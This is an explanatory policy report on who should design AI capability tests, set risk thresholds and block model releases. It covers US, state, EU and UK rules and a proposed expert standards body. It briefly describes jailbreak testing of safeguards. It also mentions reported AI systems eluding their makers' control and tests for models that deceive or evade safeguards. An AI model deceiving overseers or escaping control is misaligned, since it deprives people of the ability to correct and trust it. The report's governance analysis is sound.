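# Who should decide on AI testing, risk thresholds and blocked releases: experts, governments or the public

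## The three decisions, and what makes a decision democratically legitimate

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The order raises the wider question of who should decide how developers test advanced AI, what test result counts as too dangerous, and when someone may stop a release.

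A handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A model that helps a software team find security flaws in its own code can also help an intruder find flaws in someone else's, and a model good enough at biology to speed up vaccine work may help someone start an epidemic. Companies, government institutes and outside organisations therefore test new models for dangerous abilities, often in the weeks before release. People disagree about whether authority over this work should go to technical experts in a standards body, a government agency (with or without the power to forbid a release), or citizens chosen by lot. For now, the developers make many of the choices themselves, and they have a stake in who takes over.

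### Designing tests, setting thresholds, authorising a block

Oversight of this kind combines three powers that different bodies could hold. The first is designing the testing regime, which sets what a model is tested for, by whom, with what access and when. The second is setting the thresholds at which a duty or restriction applies. The third is the deployment block, a binding order that stops, conditions or reverses a model's release. In drink-driving enforcement, for example, neither the engineer who designs the breathalyser nor the officer who takes the driver off the road chooses the legal alcohol limit.

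A capability test measures what a model can do, or what it enables a particular person to do. The second is much harder to measure. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists what a test of the second kind should cover. The test should identify the harmful outcome, the actor and the resources that actor already has. It should also identify the bottleneck the model removes, the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise, the obstacles that remain, and whether the same ability helps defenders. Musheno proposes that CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, coordinate the writing of these tests with other federal agencies, national laboratories and independent experts.

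Results from biology show why the list matters. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If one in ten succeeded with the internet alone, about one in three would succeed with the model.) But Musheno also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-step work. A regulator who saw only the written results would worry far more than one who saw only the trial. The trial is weak evidence about the models on sale now, which are more than a year newer. Still,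 it shows that a model can help people write a protocol without measurably helping them complete the laboratory work.

A safeguard test assumes that a model has a dangerous ability and measures how hard it is to get at. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and add filters and monitoring, and testers try to get past these protections. A method that works is called a jailbreak. It may be narrow, unlocking a few answers, or universal, unlocking nearly everything the safeguards were meant to block. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that no tester has found a universal jailbreak. The company also suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. This is the account of one party to an ongoing dispute, but if it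 is right, a rule that tolerates no jailbreaks would forbid every release, so somebody has to decide how much jailbreaking to accept.

Thresholds come in three kinds. A computing-power threshold counts the arithmetic that went into training a model, in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens this gives

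6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

slightly above the line of 10²⁵ that the European Union wrote into its AI Act in 2024. A developer can do this sum before training starts, and there is little to argue about in the answer. The trouble is that computing power is only a proxy for danger. Better training methods get more ability out of the same arithmetic, and good safeguards do not change the count at all.

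A capability threshold specifies an ability, such as giving a person without scientific training substantial help in making a known pathogen. It is closer to the harm, but it needs a test, and the test may be a poor one. A risk threshold specifies a probability and a severity, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. Applying it requires estimating how many people would attempt such an attack and how often they would succeed. Suppose fifty people a year would try, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.0005 to 0.005 a year, or from one every 2,000 years to one every 200, which puts the model above the one-in-a-thousand threshold. But nobody knows how many people would really try. So the closer a threshold is to the harm people fear, the harder it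 is to agree on whether a model has crossed it.

Blocks also vary. An authority can refuse a release in advance, as drug regulators do with new medicines. It can attach conditions, such as limiting a model to vetted customers or requiring the developer to monitor its use. Or it can recall a model already on the market, which takes away something people may have built their work around. A block's effect can differ from its form on paper. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the June order was a Commerce Department letter. On paper, the order set a condition on who could use the models, but it worked as a recall until Anthropic restored customer access on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

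### Legitimacy, popularity and legality

All of these decisions bind people who did not make them. A decision is democratically legitimate if its tie to those people makes it rightful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if people believe it is. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if its power is in fact justified. Opinion polls are evidence of legitimacy in the descriptive sense. But a minister who bans an unpopular company's model on a whim may please most voters and still have had no right to do it, and a court may be right to overturn the ban even if hardly anyone approves.

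Legality is also distinct from legitimacy. GSDRC's *Alternative understandings of legitimacy* summarises the political theorist David Beetham's three levels of legitimate power: it conforms to established rules, people on both sides of the relationship share beliefs that justify those rules, and the people under it have shown their consent. A lawful order meets the first requirement but may fail the others. Anthropic made a complaint of this kind in June. It obeyed what it called a legal directive and accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this complaint, but the distinction between legality and legitimacy holds even if one doubts the complaint.

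Some philosophers think an authority can be legitimate without being democratic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Raz holds that an authority is justified if following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than judging for themselves would. A panel of virologists could pass that test for designing biology tests for AI models, even if nobody had voted for the panel. Raz's test works less well when people's reasons conflict, for example when one person would give up a lot of medical research for a little more safety and their neighbour would not.

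### Input, output and throughput

Political scientists developed their vocabulary for democratic legitimacy largely in debates about the European Union, which also makes technical rules at some distance from voters. *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) begins with the purpose of legitimacy, which is to give people a reason to comply with a policy that hurts their interests even when they could easily evade it. Scharpf infers that the need for legitimacy grows with the importance of the interests at stake. An agency that withdraws a product from hundreds of millions of users therefore needs far more of it than a committee that picks the format of a biology exam.

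Scharpf finds two sources of it in modern democracies:

- **Input legitimacy** comes from government *by* the people, when decisions respond to what the governed want. *Voters elect a parliament that promised to ban the release of models above a certain capability, and the parliament passes the ban.*
- **Output legitimacy** comes from government *for* the people, when policies solve their common problems. *A standards body that nobody elected draws a line that keeps dangerous models off the market and lets harmless ones through.*

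Scharpf denies that either input or output legitimacy can fully make up for the lack of the other. Even independent central banks and regulators have some input legitimacy, because their independence generally rests on a statute that sets their purpose and that an elected majority can amend or repeal. An expert AI body built the same way would also get some input legitimacy from its parliament, but a body that the companies set up among themselves would not. Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* raises this worry about private substitutes for public law, using Facebook's "Supreme Court" for content decisions as the example.

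Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* adds **throughput legitimacy**, which concerns what happens between input and output. It depends on whether the process works, whether those who run it are accountable, and whether it is transparent, inclusive and open to outside interests. For example, an agency might publish its test methods, hear from the developer and independent evaluators, and give written reasons before it blocks a model. Schmidt suggests that more participation and good results can each partly make up for weakness in the other, but a good procedure will not persuade the public to accept bad policy or exclusion. A corrupt, biased or incompetent procedure, however, discredits both the results and the participation.

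Schmidt infers this asymmetry in how the public reacts from European debates and does not measure it. It is still plausible for AI, since an agency with a mandate from parliament and a well-chosen threshold could lose its standing with the public by deciding in secret.

### Accountability, consultation and consent

People use "accountability" for nearly everything good in government, so a narrow definition helps. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Those consequences must be possible, but they need not happen or come from the forum itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave the penalty to parliament.

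A developer that posts its test results online is transparent but not yet accountable by Bovens's definition, because no particular forum has to examine the results and the developer faces no consequences if they are bad. If it sends the same results to an agency that can demand the raw data and hold up the release, it is accountable to that agency. The agency also needs a forum to which it must justify blocking a release, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, though this is easy to forget when setting up the developer's accountability.

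Bovens also separates accountability from consultation and participation, because they come before a decision and accountability comes after it. An agency that consulted nobody might still have to answer to parliament for what it did, and twenty town-hall meetings would not by themselves make an agency accountable.

In the widely used *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation in the US housing department, ranked eight ways of involving citizens by how much power each gives them over the outcome. The lowest two are manipulation and therapy, which Arnstein did not count as participation. Next come informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism, followed by partnership, delegated power and citizen control. In AI policy, a survey or public comment period is consultation. A citizens' panel is placation if a ministry may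 ignore its advice, but it holds delegated power if its verdict binds the ministry.

Arnstein objected that nobody has to act on the answers to a consultation, and that people often answer without knowing their options. Surveys in poor neighbourhoods repeatedly found that mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the mothers did not know what else they could ask for. Arnstein thought playgrounds might have ranked lower if they had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. Polls on AI regulation face the same objection. Brazil's data protection authority consulted the public on AI guidelines, but Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, found few details of how it had used the contributions. Consultation does sometimes work. In Denver, planners had assumed that residents needed lessons in shopping wisely. Residents explained that the overpriced local stores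 gave them credit and cashed their cheques, and they and the planners agreed on new credit institutions instead.

Arnstein admitted that the ladder is a simplification, since neither citizens nor officials are a single bloc and a real ladder might have 150 rungs. It also ranks only how much power citizens have over a decision, so a higher rung doesn't necessarily mean a better decision.

To consent is to give permission, which is more than being consulted. John Locke held that nobody can be subjected to political power without their consent, though he allowed that consent could be tacit. Tacit consent is hard to apply to AI. Someone who accepts a chatbot's terms of service makes a contract with a company but agrees to nothing about where a risk threshold should be set. People who have never used a model could also be harmed by it, for example by catching a disease it helped engineer.

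### One test result, thirteen choices

Suppose a company gives a new model 250 questions about repairing failed virology experiments. The threshold is 60%. The model gets 160 right, which is 64%, and someone says "block it". All the figures are invented. By that point, people have already made, or skipped, these choices:

| Choice | How it went in the example | Who might make it |
|---|---|---|
| Which models to test | Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Legislature, agency |
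| Which harm to test for | An engineered virus; toxins and crop diseases go untested | Legislature, security agencies, citizens' assembly |
| Whose hands to imagine the model in | A biology graduate with a rented laboratory | Security agencies, biologists |
| Which task stands in for the harm | Written questions, which are cheap and safe | Standards body, independent evaluator |
| What to compare the score with | Expert virologists, and not the same graduate with a search engine | Standards body, CAISI |
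| How hard to push the model | Five attempts per question, with software tools | Standards body, whoever runs the test |
| Who runs the test, and when | The developer's staff, ten days before release | Developer, CAISI, independent evaluator |
| Where the line falls | 60%, the experts' average | Developer, standards body, agency, legislature, citizens' assembly |
| Who gets the benefit of the doubt | The public: a score that may be over the line counts as over | Legislature, courts |
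| Whether safeguards count | No: testers switch them off, in case they fail later | Agency, standards body |
| How to weigh what a block would cost | Delayed vaccine research counts for less than a small chance of an epidemic | Legislature, agency, citizens' assembly |
| What crossing the line leads to | Refusal, where a report or a release to vetted laboratories was possible | Legislature, agency |
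| Who signs, and who hears an appeal | A minister signs and a court hears the appeal | Legislature |

Several of these could reverse the outcome without any change in the model. With one attempt per question and no tools, the model might have scored 50% and passed. The burden of proof could also reverse the outcome. If the 250 questions are a random sample of those the testers could have asked, the standard error of the score is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 250), or about 3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 58% to 70%. The threshold lies inside that interval, so the model stays off the market if the developer must prove it is below the threshold, but goes on sale if the agency must prove it is above.

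One body can make many of these choices without anyone noticing. If a developer designs the test, decides how hard to try to draw out the model's capabilities, runs the test and sets the passing score, it has made most of the choices in the table before a regulator sees any results.

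## Who makes these decisions under the rules now in force

Under nearly all the rules now in force, the developer designs most of the tests, picks most of the risk thresholds and decides whether to release. Governments have mainly required developers to write these choices down, publish them and report serious incidents. The European Union also has a standing legal power to take a model off the market. The United States has no statute granting that power, but in June it used export-control law to much the same effect.

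### The US federal government

The main federal rules on testing new models come from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several agencies until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for companies to submit models early.

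The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director must consult other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, but need not consult anyone outside government. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The public release may come later. The benchmarking covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was excellent at engineering biological viruses but mediocre at hacking could fall outside the scheme.

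Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. It does not ban licensing, so an agency can still use powers it has under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used such powers to restrict Anthropic's models.

The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A company that thinks the NSA has set the threshold in the wrong place cannot sue under the order, and neither can a citizen who thinks the threshold is too lax. Congress can question the director, but most voters will never learn where the threshold is.

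After the August deadline, the administration turned to company promises. In September, after reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the pact, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

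The order does not mention CAISI, and the Commerce Department has only a consultative role in the new scheme. Yet CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release. These agreements are also voluntary.

The centre is also in some disarray. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute is now also the acting director. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

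CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress started asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's ties to the White House have grown closer, and that staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

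Some critics worry that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could be right. But as long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders have little chance of telling whether anyone has interfered with its results.

### Bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office, the draft would establish CAISI in statute, give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 (ten times its present budget), and let it charge fees and pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

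CAISI would also license outside auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one to check whether the company follows its own published safety framework and whether that framework keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. CAISI could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or used obsolete methods. In return, for three years the draft would override state laws aimed at the development of AI models.

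In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), who works on AI law and safety, calls this the best federal framework yet proposed but opposes passing it as written because it would override too many state laws. Bullock also finds a gap in the auditing scheme. CAISI could penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but it is unclear what would happen if the auditor found the company's precautions inadequate. A developer might be able to hire an auditor, hand over every record and ignore the conclusions without penalty.

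Obernolte and Trahan then turned the frontier-model part into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925 with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would move the power to license auditors from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists nine sections, none on CAISI's budget.

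Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor hired by the developer would be the first to weigh the two.

Unlike the June draft, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

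None of these federal proposals is law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a revised bill that would let stronger state laws survive. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is also still a bill, and any bill that has not passed when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027 has to start again. Senate negotiators want a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's September report, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Their draft would also override state AI laws.

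### The states

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. A Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, was still at an early stage in June.

SB 53 places its main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have at least $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The final RAISE Act and the Massachusetts bill use the same compute and revenue thresholds.

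So elected legislators chose the computing-power threshold, and they also defined a catastrophe, as an incident with more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The company chooses nearly everything in between, including which abilities to test, how hard to push the model and what score should worry it. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, written with a dozen co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this division of labour. The companies have much of the expertise, so California trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while officials check what they claim. (One of the co-authors has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.)

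Oversight looks weak so far. Bullock points out that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory, general description of its practices. He adds that California has no realistic way to make xAI match its competitors. New York's Department of Financial Services will have some power to write more detailed rules, though Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can police Californian software companies as rigorously as a federal department could.

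Illinois SB 315 requires outside audits. Legislators in California and New York considered similar requirements but removed them, in New York after fierce opposition. The final laws in both states, like the Massachusetts bill, require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

In Illinois, the developer picks and pays its auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble, restrained mainly by the distant prospect of a lawsuit. The Illinois audits had not begun when Bullock wrote in July, so this is a prediction, but the incentive is real and the law does not explicitly empower any state agency to write rules against it.

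None of the three laws lets an official stop a release because the model is dangerous. California came closest with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required a model to be shut down completely if it became too risky, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS found no shutdown provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York, and it counts the Massachusetts bill among the least strict of the group. California's attorney general can seek penalties from a company that breaks its own published framework, but a company that follows a weak framework faces little risk of a penalty.

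California legislators also considered a way to extend SB 53 to smaller developers, but dropped it. The attorney general would have reported to the legislature if such companies might create catastrophic risk, and the legislature would then have had to pass a new law to cover them. CSIS calls this slower than the European method but more democratic.

### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects.

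The European threshold covers many more models than the American ones. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, according to CSIS. The true numbers are probably higher, because Epoch can count only the models whose training compute it can estimate.

The Commission selects a scientific panel of independent experts to advise on these decisions. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send a formal alert to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but the panel cannot block anything itself.

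The AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations, using outside experts if it chooses. If a developer's precautions fall short, the Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these demands with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Models do not need approval before release, though, and those on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

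The developer still does most of the testing. The Act requires it to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but CSIS notes that the text gives no details on how. The details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can sign to show that they comply. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the drafting groups. The Commission counted nearly a thousand participants from AI developers, smaller companies, universities, copyright holders and civil society groups. The large developers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

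Critics call this process technocratic, with some justification. Most of the thousand participants took part because of their job or a cause they supported, and nobody chose ordinary Europeans by lot to join them. CSIS adds that many of the same companies, experts and civil society groups influenced both the European and the American rules, that some of the groups had the same philanthropic funders, and that the Global South was absent.

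Defenders reply that elected bodies passed the law. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the national governments adopted it two months later. That gives the Commission some input legitimacy, by Scharpf's reasoning about independent regulators. This is a good reply for the 10²⁵ threshold and the power to recall a model, because both are in the text Parliament voted on.

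That answer is weaker for the Code. The Act lets developers evaluate their own models, but the Code requires signatories to bring in an outside evaluator unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find a suitable expert. Companies complained that this went beyond the Act, while Bengio insisted that they should not "grade their own homework". He may well be right about the policy, but the drafters added a requirement that the elected legislators had left out.

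The companies' complaint is somewhat weaker because they can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did. A citizen who thinks the Code is too lax has no equivalent option and can only hope that the Commission or a member of Parliament raises the issue.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has the better-funded testing body but no law of this kind to back it. The AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, designs its own tests and publishes some of the results. It relies on developers for access before release, and it cannot block the release of a model that does badly. The minister in charge answers to Parliament for the institute's work, but developers do not have to answer to anyone for ignoring it.

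Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants an international agreement first. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

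A parliamentary committee called in September for a dedicated AI bill. In December, *Business Quarter* reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that Burnham had indicated international principles should come first. That order may make sense, because a British rule alone would do little about a model built in California. But until there is a bill, Parliament has no occasion to vote on a risk threshold or a power to block releases, and the Compact is so far only a plan.

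### The systems compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026. It leaves out the bills in Congress.

| System | Who designs the tests | Who sets the thresholds | Who can block a release | How the public takes part | Who reviews the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Developers; security agencies for hacking; CAISI by agreement | NSA director for "covered" models; developers for the rest | Nobody under the June order; the Commerce Department has used export controls | Elections | Congress; the June order gives nobody a right to sue |
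| California SB 53 | Developers | Legislature for size; developers for risk | Nobody | Elections; anyone can read the published frameworks | Attorney general and courts, if a company breaks the law |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers | Legislature for size; developers for risk | Nobody | As in California | Department of Financial Services, attorney general and courts |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers | Legislature for size; developers for risk | Nobody | As in California | An auditor the developer hires; state authorities and courts |
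| Massachusetts S. 2630 (a bill) | Developers | Legislature for size; developers for risk | Nobody | Elections and the debate on the bill | State authorities and courts |
| European Union | Developers, with the Code as a guide; the AI Office can run its own | Parliament and Council wrote the 10²⁵ line, which the Commission can change; developers for risk | The Commission, which can restrict, withdraw or recall | Elections; organisations took part in drafting the Code | EU courts |
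| United Kingdom | Developers; the AI Security Institute by agreement | Developers | Nobody under a dedicated AI law | Elections | Parliament, for the institute's work only |

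## The case for a standards body run by technical experts

AI developers now design most of the tests and set most of the risk thresholds for their own models. One obvious reform is to give that work to specialists who do not work for them. The best-known plan is in Demis Hassabis's essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026). Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, one of the first companies the proposed standards body would test.

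### The Hassabis proposal

Hassabis wants the US to set up a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, which releases models for anyone to download and modify. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, which draws on an interview with him, adds that independent members would hold a majority and that some would be winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The industry would provide most of the money, because good testers and the computing power they need are expensive.

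The plan would work roughly like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks (standard tests with scores) and the results that make a model "Frontier-class". It revises them as models improve. The rules could cover any model that qualifies, whatever its country of origin and whether or not anyone can download it. Other models are exempt.
2. Developers of frontier models voluntarily submit them up to 30 days before release. The body tests for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and other high-risk fields, and looks for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories help where national security is involved.
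3. The body updates its tests, perhaps every quarter at first. The developers help to write the early ones. Later the body writes its own and keeps them secret, so that nobody can train a model for the exam.
4. Once the testing has proved "effective and robust", a model has to pass before its developer can release it in the US.
5. If the situation becomes serious enough, the body coordinates a slowdown among the leading developers.

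The main weakness of a computing-power threshold is that it misses dangerous models trained with little computing power. Benchmarks avoid this, but they also let the standards body decide whom it regulates. FINRA cannot extend its authority to other businesses by changing a test, because Congress defined what a stockbroker is.

The last two steps are the vaguest, because Hassabis does not specify who would decide that the tests work well enough to become compulsory, or that a slowdown is necessary. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Yoshua Bengio understood the pragmatic reasons for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a precise roadmap to a mandatory one. A slowdown would also need the government's backing because competitors who agree among themselves to hold back products risk an antitrust case.

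Hassabis thinks some questions are too big for technologists to settle alone. He lists which economic models would help everyone thrive once scarcity ends, what values people want to live by, what will give life meaning, and how the human condition might change. He doesn't list how large a chance of an epidemic to accept, though under his plan the standards body would in effect decide this whenever it chose what counts as a pass.

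People who seldom agree welcomed the essay. Kahn reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. The rival plans differ mainly in who makes the final decision. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency with the power to block releases from the start, while Altman wants an international forum led by the US.

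### How FINRA works, and what a court said about it

FINRA is a private non-profit corporation that writes rules, inspects its members, fines them and occasionally expels them. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels generally has to close.

Congress authorised this kind of self-regulation in 1938 and put a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in charge of it. FINRA has to file its proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. The SEC can rewrite FINRA's existing rules on its own initiative. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, which reviews the case afresh, and then to a federal appeals court. In Bovens's terms, FINRA is accountable to the SEC because it has to justify itself to an agency that can overrule it.

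In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington decided *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, which concerned a gap in this arrangement. A FINRA panel had found that Alpine, a Utah brokerage, had overcharged its customers and misused their money. The panel ordered Alpine to stop and ordered its expulsion, which Alpine appealed. FINRA then accused the firm of ignoring the order to stop and began a fast-track proceeding. If Alpine lost, its expulsion would take effect at once, before the SEC reviewed it.

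Two of the three judges thought that Alpine would probably win on this point. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private organisation may help exercise government power only if a public agency supervises it, and a review that comes after the firm has closed provides little supervision. The court therefore barred FINRA from carrying out an expulsion until the SEC had reviewed it or Alpine had let the time for seeking review run out. It allowed the fast-track hearing to continue, though the third judge would have stopped that too. The ruling is preliminary and comes from one appeals court, so it does not settle the constitutional question.

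Requiring AI models to pass a private body's test before release would run into the same problem. If failing the test were enough to keep a model off the US market, the developer could argue, as Alpine did, that a private organisation had used government power without supervision. The court protected Alpine by letting it stay in business during the review. That remedy would be harder to apply to AI, because releasing a model during the review would defeat the purpose of testing it beforehand. Congress could instead forbid the release of any frontier model until a federal agency has confirmed the result, but then the agency would have the power to block releases, and the standards body would advise it.

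### Why elected politicians might tie their own hands

The general case for insulating such decisions from elections owes much to the political scientist Giandomenico Majone, who was writing mainly about European regulators. In *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996), he starts from the fact that voters give politicians power for only a few years. A government cannot bind the next one, and it may be tempted to break its own promises when an election approaches. This badly damages policies that work only if people expect them to last. Politicians can make such a policy credible by handing it to a body that has a narrow task and does not face elections.

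Central banks are the standard example. A government that has promised low inflation is tempted to cut interest rates before an election, because the extra jobs come quickly and the higher prices come later. Workers and firms know this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country ends up with the inflation and without the jobs. An independent bank has less reason to give in. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), compared 16 rich countries and found lower inflation where the central bank was more independent, with no visible cost in growth or unemployment. (The comparison can't rule out that a country like Germany, where voters especially disliked inflation, would have kept it low anyway.)

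A government could face a similar temptation over AI. Suppose a minister announces that no model scoring above 60% on a virology test may go on sale. Eight months later the country's largest AI company has a model at 64%, a foreign competitor has just released something similar, and an election is three weeks away. The minister now has strong reasons to grant an exception. Developers who expect this will spend less on safeguards from the start. An expert board whose members serve fixed terms would find it easier to refuse the exception.

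In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Stavros Gadinis argues for independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. The reported plan to move senior CAISI officials to the White House makes his concern about political control less hypothetical.

Experts insulated from elections still need a justification for their authority, and for Majone much of it comes from results, which Scharpf would call output legitimacy. The comparison with central banks is weaker here, because nobody can count the epidemics a standards body prevented, whereas inflation figures are published every month.

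A small calculation shows how bad the problem is. Take a model that, as in the invented example of fifty would-be attackers, raises the chance of a successful attack from 0.0005 to 0.005 a year. Over ten years, the chance of seeing no attack at all is

- 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 95.1% if the model goes on sale, and
- 0.9995¹⁰ ≈ 99.5% if the standards body blocks it.

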